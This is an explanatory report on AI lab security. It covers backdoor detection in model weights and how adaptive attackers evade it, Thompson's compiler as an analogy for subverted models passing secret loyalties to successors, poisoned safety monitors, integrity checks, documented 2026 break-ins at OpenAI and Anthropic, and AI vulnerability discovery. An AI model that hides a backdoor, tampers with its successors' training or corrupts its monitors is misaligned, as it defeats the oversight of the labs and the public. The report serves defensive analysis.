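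*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger by reading the model's weights, without running the model. In tests on two small models, the method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method, it found none of the 16 backdoors tested, and the backdoors still worked. High detection rates on ordinary backdoors are therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who has studied it.

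A lab that finds a backdoor still has to remove it, and ordinary safety training does not do this reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites more specialised training that removed backdoors better and didn't require knowing the trigger. Restoring a version of the model from before the tampering is safer, if the lab can work out when it happened.

### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that no reading of source code would reveal. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson's altered compiler recognised the login program, which checks users' passwords, and added a secret password of his own while translating it. The login program's source stayed unchanged, but at this stage anyone who read the compiler's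 source could still have found the added code.

Thompson hid the change to the compiler as well. A compiler is itself a program, and programmers usually translate its source with an existing copy of the compiler. Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it translated that source. He could then delete the changes from the source, and the compromised compiler would still turn the clean source into another compromised compiler. He concluded that checking source code cannot protect someone who relies on untrusted tools to translate it.

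Much of this applies to models that help build their successors. A lab may use a model to write training code, produce examples, filter data and grade answers. If someone has subverted that model, it could pass its hidden behaviour to its successor while the reviewed code looks clean. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with training so that later models share their loyalty. The subliminal learning experiments lend this some support by showing that traits can pass between models through harmless-looking data.

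Thompson's trick copied itself perfectly because a compiler follows exact rules, but training is much less exact. A successor also learns from a huge amount of data that the subverted model did not write, which could weaken the hidden behaviour. A simple backdoor need not affect the model's other work, so it would not necessarily spread to a successor. To pass on its loyalty deliberately, a model would need to scheme over the long term in a way that Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot. None of the experiments described here followed a planted behaviour through several generations of models.

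Compilers also have a better defence than models. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later showed how to expose Thompson's trick with a second, independent compiler. The tester uses the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit. Models have no practical equivalent, because two untampered training runs usually produce different weights, and repeating a frontier run would be extremely expensive. A hidden behaviour is therefore harder to rule out in a model than in a compiler, though it is less likely to be passed on perfectly.

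### Records, approvals and fingerprints

Banerjee and Aarne say that nobody has produced a framework for integrity comparable to RAND's levels for weight theft, though the SL5 draft covers part of the problem. The basic tools come from ordinary software security, and none of them checks everything.

A lab can keep signed records of where its data came from, who changed its code and which versions went into each training run. A signature identifies who approved an item, but that person may have been wrong to approve it. Similarly, a record can show which website a document came from, but not why a stranger wrote it. The records are probably most useful after the lab finds poisoned data, when it needs to know which other models were trained on it.

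Requiring two people to approve each change makes it harder for one disloyal employee, or someone with one stolen login, to alter a training run. It doesn't help much if the change looks harmless to both approvers. As agents write more code, reviewers have more to read and may rely on another AI model to check it. If that model comes from the same compromised source as the coding agent, it could miss the same flaw.

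Reproducible builds let independent teams compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical programs. This can expose a build machine that secretly adds something. But if every team uses the same corrupted compiler, their programs will match even though all of them are compromised. The method also covers only the programs that train and serve the model, since the training itself is not reproducible in this way.

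A lab can detect changes to the weights by calculating a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. The lab signs the hash, stores it where an intruder cannot alter it, and checks the file against it whenever a server loads the model. This protects well against someone swapping the stored file, provided that the checking software has not been tampered with. Labs often compress a model before serving it, which creates a new file that needs its own hash, and an intruder could alter the model before that hash is calculated.

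A matching fingerprint shows that the file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the model was sound at that time. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data before signing would still have a valid fingerprint. Behavioural tests can help, but they only find behaviour that the testers manage to provoke.

A lab can also limit the harm from a model it cannot fully trust. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in sandboxes, giving them few permissions and checking risky commands before they run. These measures don't depend on finding the trigger, because the agent still has to issue the harmful command. They work less well against an agent that writes subtle flaws into code, because no single action looks dangerous. An attacker inside the training process might also corrupt the monitor that checks the commands. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026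 result in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with side effects small enough to escape testing. A lab that relies on such a monitor should therefore build it using different data and different people from those used to build the agent.

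## Why do capable organisations still get broken into?

A lab has to run its defences inside an ordinary company that hires and pays people, sells subscriptions and rents software. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ security specialists, yet in 2026 outside security researchers got into internal systems at each company, under schemes that invite outsiders to look for flaws. The weaknesses they used exist at almost every large organisation, and a lab can reduce them but probably not get rid of them.

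### One gap is enough

A defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one that works. A breach can therefore be likely even when each system is fairly safe. Suppose a company uses 200 services, including its email, payroll, customer forum and code storage, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in any year. If a breach of one service doesn't affect the chance of a breach of another, the company has about an 87% chance of at least one serious breach that year.

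Each service then has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a serious breach. The chance that all 200 do so is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. The company therefore has about an 87% chance of at least one serious breach, and on average it will have two a year.

The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how hard it is to solve the problem by improving each service a little. Halving every service's risk lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 87% to 63%. To get it below 5%, the company would have to cut each service's risk to about 1 in 3,900. Using fewer services may be easier. With 20 services instead of 200, each still at 1%, the chance is 18%. This is one reason designers of the most secure data centres start by removing everything they can do without.

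### Shared causes and internal barriers

In a real company, many services rely on the same login system, cloud provider or piece of code, so their risks are not independent. Suppose half of each service's risk comes from a login system that all 200 share. The chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 87% to about 63%. But in one year out of 200, the login system fails and an intruder can enter every service at once. If the services were independent, ten breaches in the same year would happen only about once in 25,000 years. Shared causes make breaches less frequent but much worse, so a company that only counts incidents could think it had become safer.

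An intruder who breaches the payroll system can reach the model weights only if there is a route from one to the other, so companies build internal barriers to block such routes. The table is calculated for 200 independent services, each with a 1% chance of being breached, and barriers that each stop nine out of ten intruders.

| Independent barriers between each service and the weights | Yearly chance that an intruder reaches the weights |
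|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| One | 18% |
| Two | 2% |
| Three | 0.2% |

A single barrier reduces risk as much as cutting the risk of all 200 services to a tenth. This helps explain why RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and eight at SL5. But if one stolen login gets an attacker through two barriers, they work as one, and the risk is 18% instead of 2%. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists the independence of security controls among its lessons.

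Barriers also give the defender more chances to notice an intruder. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to take several steps without raising an alarm, and the defender needs to catch only one of them. If each step has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm in time, the defender has a 67% chance of stopping an intruder who needs five steps, but only a 36% chance of stopping one who needs two. Anything that shortens the route to valuable data therefore helps the intruder, even if it adds no new way in.

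### What testing cannot rule out

A company can hire testers to look for gaps before attackers do, but if the testers find nothing, the company knows only that the attacks they tried did not work. Testers can't try every possible input, even on a small program. A web form with ten fields and 100 possible entries in each has 100 billion billion combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than three million years to get through them.

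Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that a defender can find far more flaws than an attacker and still miss the one the attacker finds. Suppose a large program has a million flaws, and each hour of testing has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one flaw. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but these are only 1% of the total, so the chance that they include the attacker's flaw is about 1%.

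This calculation understates the defender's chances in one respect. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so attackers and defenders often find the same ones, and a defender who looks first gains more than the example suggests. But the calculation also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw as soon as someone finds it, which overstates the defender's chances.

Test results also go out of date when people change the system. In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes did not always go through security testing. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

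### Code that nobody in the company has read

A company that tested all of its own code would still have tested only part of the code it runs. Programmers build on packages published by other people, and those packages use still more packages. Nobody in the company has read most of this code, and new versions arrive all the time.

An attacker who tampers with one popular software package can reach every company that installs it. In 2026, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud did this through TanStack, a collection of free tools for building websites. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that the attackers used two OpenAI employees' devices to get into a limited number of the company's internal code repositories and took some credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or gained further access.

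The attack also exposed the certificates that computers and phones use to check that an app comes from OpenAI, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. A thief with those certificates might have been able to pass off malicious software as OpenAI's. OpenAI detected no such use but began replacing the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps before 12 June.

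Installing new versions more slowly would give other people time to notice tampering. But it would also leave old flaws in place for longer, which is what went wrong on OpenAI's public forum.

### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

Outside developers discuss OpenAI's products on a forum that runs on Discourse, an open-source discussion program. Discourse relies on another open-source component to process pictures. That component's developers had fixed a serious flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). So the forum's safety depended on two groups that OpenAI didn't run.

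In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security startup, used the flaw to take over the forum's server. They were working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

The forum should not have given attackers a way into other systems, but employees signed in to it through the same login system that controlled their access to internal services, and that system did not properly separate the two. The researchers were able to take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee's Codex account was connected to the company's private code on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code.

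Three boundaries had now failed: the one around the forum's server, the one between the forum and employees' other accounts, and the one between a coding account and the internal repository. The employee's account had permission to reach the code, which a coding agent needs to be of much use, so nothing had malfunctioned at the third boundary. Each connection saved somebody time, but together they made a short route from a public website to private code.

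To prove what they could do, the researchers opened a pull request in the internal repository, which is a proposed code change that other programmers normally review before accepting. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they then stopped, without studying or downloading the source code. According to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*, they went from the first hint of a flaw to full internal access in less than 72 hours. Deutscher dates the break-in to June, but Hacktron's own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), gives 25 July.

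OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours of the report. It restricted what a forum login could do, cancelled the affected sessions and paid the researchers $6,500.

Accounts differ on how valuable the code was. Deutscher cites sources who told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI told Reuters that its main repository does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, such as the weights. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts could be true, since the repository could hold methods a rival would want without holding the most sensitive ones.

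The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to help write the exploit. It worked on their own copy of the forum software but failed on OpenAI's forum, which had an additional safeguard. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and by Deutscher's account the new model quickly found a way around the safeguard, although OpenAI had changed nothing. A lab that bases its security on what attackers can do today may therefore have very little warning before attackers become more capable.

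Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI for the operation. That budget and a few days' work fit RAND's OC2 category, which covers individual professional hackers. The comparison isn't exact, because Hacktron had three specialists and used a version of Claude with some restrictions relaxed for authorised security research. But it needed far fewer people and far less time than the ten professionals and several months in RAND's description of OC3.

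### From vendors' software to Anthropic's Slack

The other break-in came through business software. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, DOGE, were taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. They tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to attack programs that Anthropic gets from outside vendors for sales and administrative work, and within 12 hours the agents had found ways into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post reported this on 26 October 2026, based on Cathedral's own report.

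The boundary between Anthropic and its vendors failed. A sales program has to connect to company data to be useful, so a flaw in it can expose that data even if the company's own code is well written. In the Fireworks AI break-in, a stolen key similarly gave access to a store of data at Cursor. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the vendors.

The companies disagree about what the agents reached. Cathedral's report lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including basic account records and some customers' and partners' business contact details. It did not confirm the categories of data that Cathedral listed, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said that nobody reached its source code, its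 model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Inc. Russia adds that Anthropic disconnected the affected services until the vendors confirmed they had fixed the flaws, and that it found no sign that anyone else had used them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice.

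Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Cathedral, which has raised $160 million, sells AI-driven security to companies and the US government and benefits if readers are alarmed. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. He called the discovery serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. His view counts for more than either company's, though he did not review Anthropic's internal records.

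A lab can limit what a compromised vendor exposes by restricting which data each vendor's program may read and by putting barriers between those programs and anything more valuable. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted by TechRadar, therefore overstated the problem when he said that a company is only as secure as the weakest vendor it connects to, and that no amount of in-house engineering changes this. Slack is hard to restrict in these ways, however, because staff use it for both casual conversation and unpublished research. If Cathedral did read messages about Anthropic's advanced models, it obtained the kind of information a rival would want without reaching the weights.

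The break-ins by the startups Hacktron and Cathedral are strong evidence that outsiders could enter AI labs' ordinary business systems. They provide almost no evidence about how well the protections around the model weights would resist an attack, because Hacktron stopped once it had proved its access and Cathedral says it limited what it touched. Neither has said that it tried to reach the weights and failed. Infobae usefully distinguishes the labs' closely guarded models from the ordinary office software through which it says the intruders entered, but its conclusion that the protections around the models held doesn't follow.

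### Who pays for security, and who suffers without it

Anderson argued that companies leave these familiar weaknesses unfixed because the people who could prevent a breach often aren't the people who would suffer from it. His best-known example is cash machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks could dismiss most complaints, so they grew careless and fraud spread. American banks spent less on security but used the money better, because they would have to cover the losses.

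Software has the same problem. When Discourse delayed a fix, it put OpenAI's code at risk rather than its own. OpenAI's bounty covered the flaw in its own login system but not the one in Discourse, the forum software where the attack started. The limit is understandable, since OpenAI can't repair other companies' products and might have to pay for a great many reports. But it gives researchers less reason to look for flaws in Discourse, even ones that could lead to OpenAI's internal code.

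Buyers can't easily reward careful vendors either. A company choosing a sales program can easily compare prices and features, but it can't see how well the vendor wrote the code, so a vendor that spends heavily on security may lose to a cheaper competitor. Even cloud companies that rent out AI hardware are hard to judge. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* describes a Lava Labs report that lists certification gaps and providers' lack of openness among its ten main risks.

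A lab also suffers only part of the harm when someone steals its model. If criminals used stolen weights to attack hospitals, the patients would suffer most. But the lab bears the whole burden of prevention, including the slower research that comes with strict access rules, so even well-meaning managers may spend less on security than would be best for everyone. This problem is smaller when a breach would hurt the lab directly, as theft by a competitor or a scandal before a share sale would. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public, which gives them a financial reason to avoid embarrassing breaches but also a reason to keep releasing new products.

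### People who already have access

Employees can steal secrets without breaking in because they already have access to the network. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period, he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese technology company and setting up another himself. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

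The material Ding took described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them to train large models. It included no model weights. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Two thousand pages of plain text take up only a few megabytes, so egress limits would hardly have slowed him.

He also had plenty of time. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first uploads, and resigned less than two weeks later. Google said in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) that it had strict safeguards against such thefts and had quickly referred the case to law enforcement after its investigation. The safeguards evidently did not stop the copying, though the investigation led to a prosecution.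 In a separate case, the US Department of Justice alleges that two other people who worked at Google sent company files, including trade secrets, to channels on an outside messaging platform.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations in the OpenAI case. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors say he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he had no permission to enter. An employee found it about two days later. According to Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, surveillance footage showed him near the room several times, and the company later found a similar device in his bag. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

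Prosecutors also say that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who encouraged him to leave OpenAI and join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They do not claim in the court filing that this person told him to plant the recorder or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI defendant’s Saudi royal contacts*. The defence says he had planned to move to Saudi Arabia for family and immigration reasons. He faces a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years (UA.News, *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*). Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reports that he was free on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case.

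Whatever the court decides, most computer security, including encryption, egress limits and hardware login keys, does nothing to stop a hidden microphone from recording secrets that people say aloud. That is why the proposed protection levels for algorithmic insights include soundproof rooms and bans on personal devices, which seem excessive for an ordinary technology company.

An outsider who can see what a company's employees see can do much the same harm as an insider. In early 2023, a hacker entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its AI technologies. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. GZERO Media identifies the hacker as a private individual and reports that some employees concluded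 a foreign state could do the same.

OpenAI's executives told staff about a hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or outside authorities, according to *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024). A spokesperson later said the company had identified and fixed the underlying problem.

Reuters reports that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. This is reassuring about the more restricted systems, but it also means that anyone who took over a single employee's account could have read information worth stealing.

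### Speed, openness and need-to-know access

Companies could limit this kind of damage through need-to-know access, which lets people see only what they need for their own work. Intelligence agencies have long used it, but AI labs have been slower to adopt it, partly because the field grew out of universities, where scientists openly discuss their results. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of this openness to attract staff and encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs.

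This openness extended to OpenAI's code. The company stored most of it in a single large repository, according to five people familiar with its practices, and anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Many software companies organise their code this way because it makes the code easier to reuse and fix. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but it offers less protection now that AI agents can search through that much material.

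Some OpenAI employees had worried about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They told senior managers and board members that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the forum intrusion.

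Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Even managers who care about security can face this pressure, because a lab that slows down alone to protect its work may fall behind, though none would lose its place if every lab slowed down. Anderson described a similar pattern in the software business, where a company that releases a product early can win customers who later find it hard to leave. It can then make sense for the company to ship first and fix the flaws afterwards, though its customers bear some of the risk.

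Companies are also building AI data centres faster than they are securing them, according to the Lava Labs report. Suitable chips are scarce, so operators often accept less suitable ones, which may be worse at keeping different customers' work separate.

OpenAI disputes that it neglects security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company also says it has restricted access to sensitive work and has had a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, who became its chief information security officer in October 2024.

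The critics' account relies mostly on unnamed people, and some of it may be out of date. But the July break-in supports part of it, because three outsiders reached the shared repository with a few days' work, almost two years after Stuckey arrived. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, a large commitment that came only after Hacktron's break-in and the Hugging Face incident.

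Stricter access rules hamper research. A researcher who can't read another team's code may spend a week rebuilding something that already exists, or miss a flaw that a colleague would have spotted. A lab can avoid much of this by restricting only the methods a rival would want most and leaving the rest open, which is roughly what OpenAI says it now does. This works only if the lab correctly identifies those methods and staff keep them out of general Slack channels.

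The same limits have to apply to the AI tools that employees use to search company documents. According to the court filing in his case, Alfozan used an internal OpenAI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters does not report whether he had permission to read those documents.

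## Do AI systems find flaws that people missed?

Hacktron and Cathedral, the startups that broke into OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems, both used AI models. Their break-ins show that AI can help skilled people find a way in, but not that people would have missed those flaws without it. Software that experts have examined for decades is a better test, because many capable people have already missed any serious flaw that remains.

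### Why the work suits a machine

A large program can have millions of lines of code, so human reviewers have to choose which ones to read. They tend to skip old code that they assume somebody else has checked. An AI model doesn't get tired or bored, so a company can run it on every important file. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. A model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. Separate copies then search different files, starting with the highest rated.

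A model's training data also includes many past flaws. This can help the model find new ones, because programmers often repeat each other's mistakes, but it also makes tests on known flaws unreliable, since the model may have memorized the answers. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to test models on zero-days, which can't have been in the training data.

Because each attempt is cheap, a search can succeed even if almost every attempt fails. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular flaw. A thousand independent attempts would cost $20,000 and have about an 86% chance of finding it.

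For many flaws, a computer can check the results, so a person doesn't have to review thousands of attempts. The main example is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task. Such an error can let an attacker crash the program or take control of it. To test for a suspected error, a model can write an input meant to trigger it, run the program and check whether it crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 112 Firefox bug reports that had passed this kind of check, and that all 112 were real.

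Automatic checking also makes it easier to train models to find flaws. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a crash provides one without a human judge. A lab could give a model thousands of programs to practise on and reward each success. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Training of this kind therefore may not explain this model's ability, but it is an obvious way for labs to improve later models.

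Some flaws don't cause a crash. For example, a login page might let people in without a password because its designers overlooked a case, even though the code runs as written. To recognise such a logic flaw, a model has to work out what the designers intended. Carlini and colleagues say they can verify these findings much less reliably than flaws that cause crashes.

### First finds in real software

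In 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero security team, found a memory error in SQLite, the most widely deployed open-source database engine. According to ITPro, Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. But SecurityWeek reported that the affected version had not yet been released, so people had had little time to find the error.

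A second SQLite flaw affected every version before the developers fixed it in June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the developers' advisory, which confirms that the flaw was real. Google's *A summer of security* (2025) says that its Big Sleep agent found the flaw using leads from the company's threat intelligence team, and that until then only attackers had known about it.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was a broader test. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of the contest, says entrants had to build fully autonomous systems that find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction.

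Organisers planted flaws in the code to score the results. In the August 2025 final, the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. DARPA reported that this was 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% at the semifinals a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total as 70, which lowers the share to 77%.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the 18 real flaws the teams also found matter more here. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that six were in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and that the teams supplied 11 patches. The open-source projects' maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Eighteen is modest given the 54 million lines of code the systems had to search, although the contest mainly rewarded work on planted flaws. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026,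 DARPA paid the finalists to work on important open-source projects. The finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 of these projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Flaws that survived decades of review

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's researchers put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask it to find a vulnerability. They say the model found almost all of the flaws it discovered without further human help.

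The oldest flaw found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. Two small mistakes in the code that handles network traffic combined to cause it, and neither did any harm in normal use. The search took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

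The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which most major video services use to process video. It found this flaw and several others in several hundred runs, which cost about $10,000 in total. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw that let a stranger on the internet take full control of a machine running a common file-sharing service. The model wrote a working exploit for that flaw within several hours.

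The FreeBSD flaw suggests that people missed these flaws because nobody had the time to look, rather than because they were hard to find. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively simple, and treat it as an example of a flaw in code that people skip.

Lack of testing is a less convincing explanation for FFmpeg. Security researchers have fuzzed it for years, feeding it many randomly generated files and watching for crashes. But the flaw appears only when a file divides a video frame into tens of thousands of pieces, while real videos use a handful. Random testing is unlikely to produce such a file. Someone reading the code can notice that it mishandles very large numbers, so people may have missed the flaw because they hadn't read the code carefully enough.

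Lack of time less easily explains why people hadn't found PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP programming language, which about 70% of websites reportedly use. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that researchers had raised the possibility of such an attack as early as 2004 but couldn't make one work. In 2026, two groups using AI succeeded independently, the security company Calif with OpenAI's models and Wiz with a Google model. The PHP Foundation announced the flaws that October. Because researchers had suspected a problem since 2004, they had not simply overlooked it, but it is unclear how many experts had tried to make an attack work in that time, or for how long.

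### How many findings hold up

A model that is usually wrong could still produce a few striking examples, so the share of its reports that are correct also matters. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

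Anthropic (2026) also publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, recorded the May figures in the table.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The number of fixes is the best measure of how many flaws maintainers have accepted as real, though it lags because fixing takes time. Anthropic lists 3,635 reports as acknowledged, which means only that a maintainer replied. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false positives. By November, the outside firms had judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But they count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely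 to fix it, for example because nobody can reach the faulty code.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found the early figures suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. But the company also benefits from impressive numbers, and outsiders can't easily verify its claim that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within a month.

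Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding before it releases the details, so that it cannot rewrite the finding afterwards. The hashes don't stop it from choosing which successes to describe at length. Public advisories are stronger evidence that AI systems find flaws people missed. By November they included flaws in Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL and the web server nginx, all software that many people had already examined.

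Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. The detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard showed 421. The ledger also listed 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Garrity therefore doubted Anthropic's reported rate of real findings, which was then 91.4%. But most reports were still unresolved, and maintainers may take longer to fix a flaw than Anthropic takes to withdraw a bad report, so the ratio of fixes to withdrawals could improve.

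Among findings whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that its paid reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may know better than outside reviewers whether attackers can reach a piece of code in practice, but they might also prefer to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest because it sells data on vulnerabilities, but he agrees that AI tools are very valuable for finding them.

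Results from companies that search their own code avoid some of these problems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's engineers know the code and had to decide what was worth fixing. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic says Cloudflare's team considers the false positive rate better than human testers'.

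### The flood of reports

Anyone can ask a chatbot to find a bug and send the answer to a maintainer, who may be a volunteer and must check whether the bug is real. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026), many open-source projects have complained about large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some have shut down their bug bounty programmes.

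Even the most capable models produce some bad reports, so their findings need checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed five findings from Mythos Preview. Garrity writes that three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five reports are too few to estimate an error rate.

AI bug reports are much better when the sender checks them first. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings, more than most maintainers could have gone through themselves, to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

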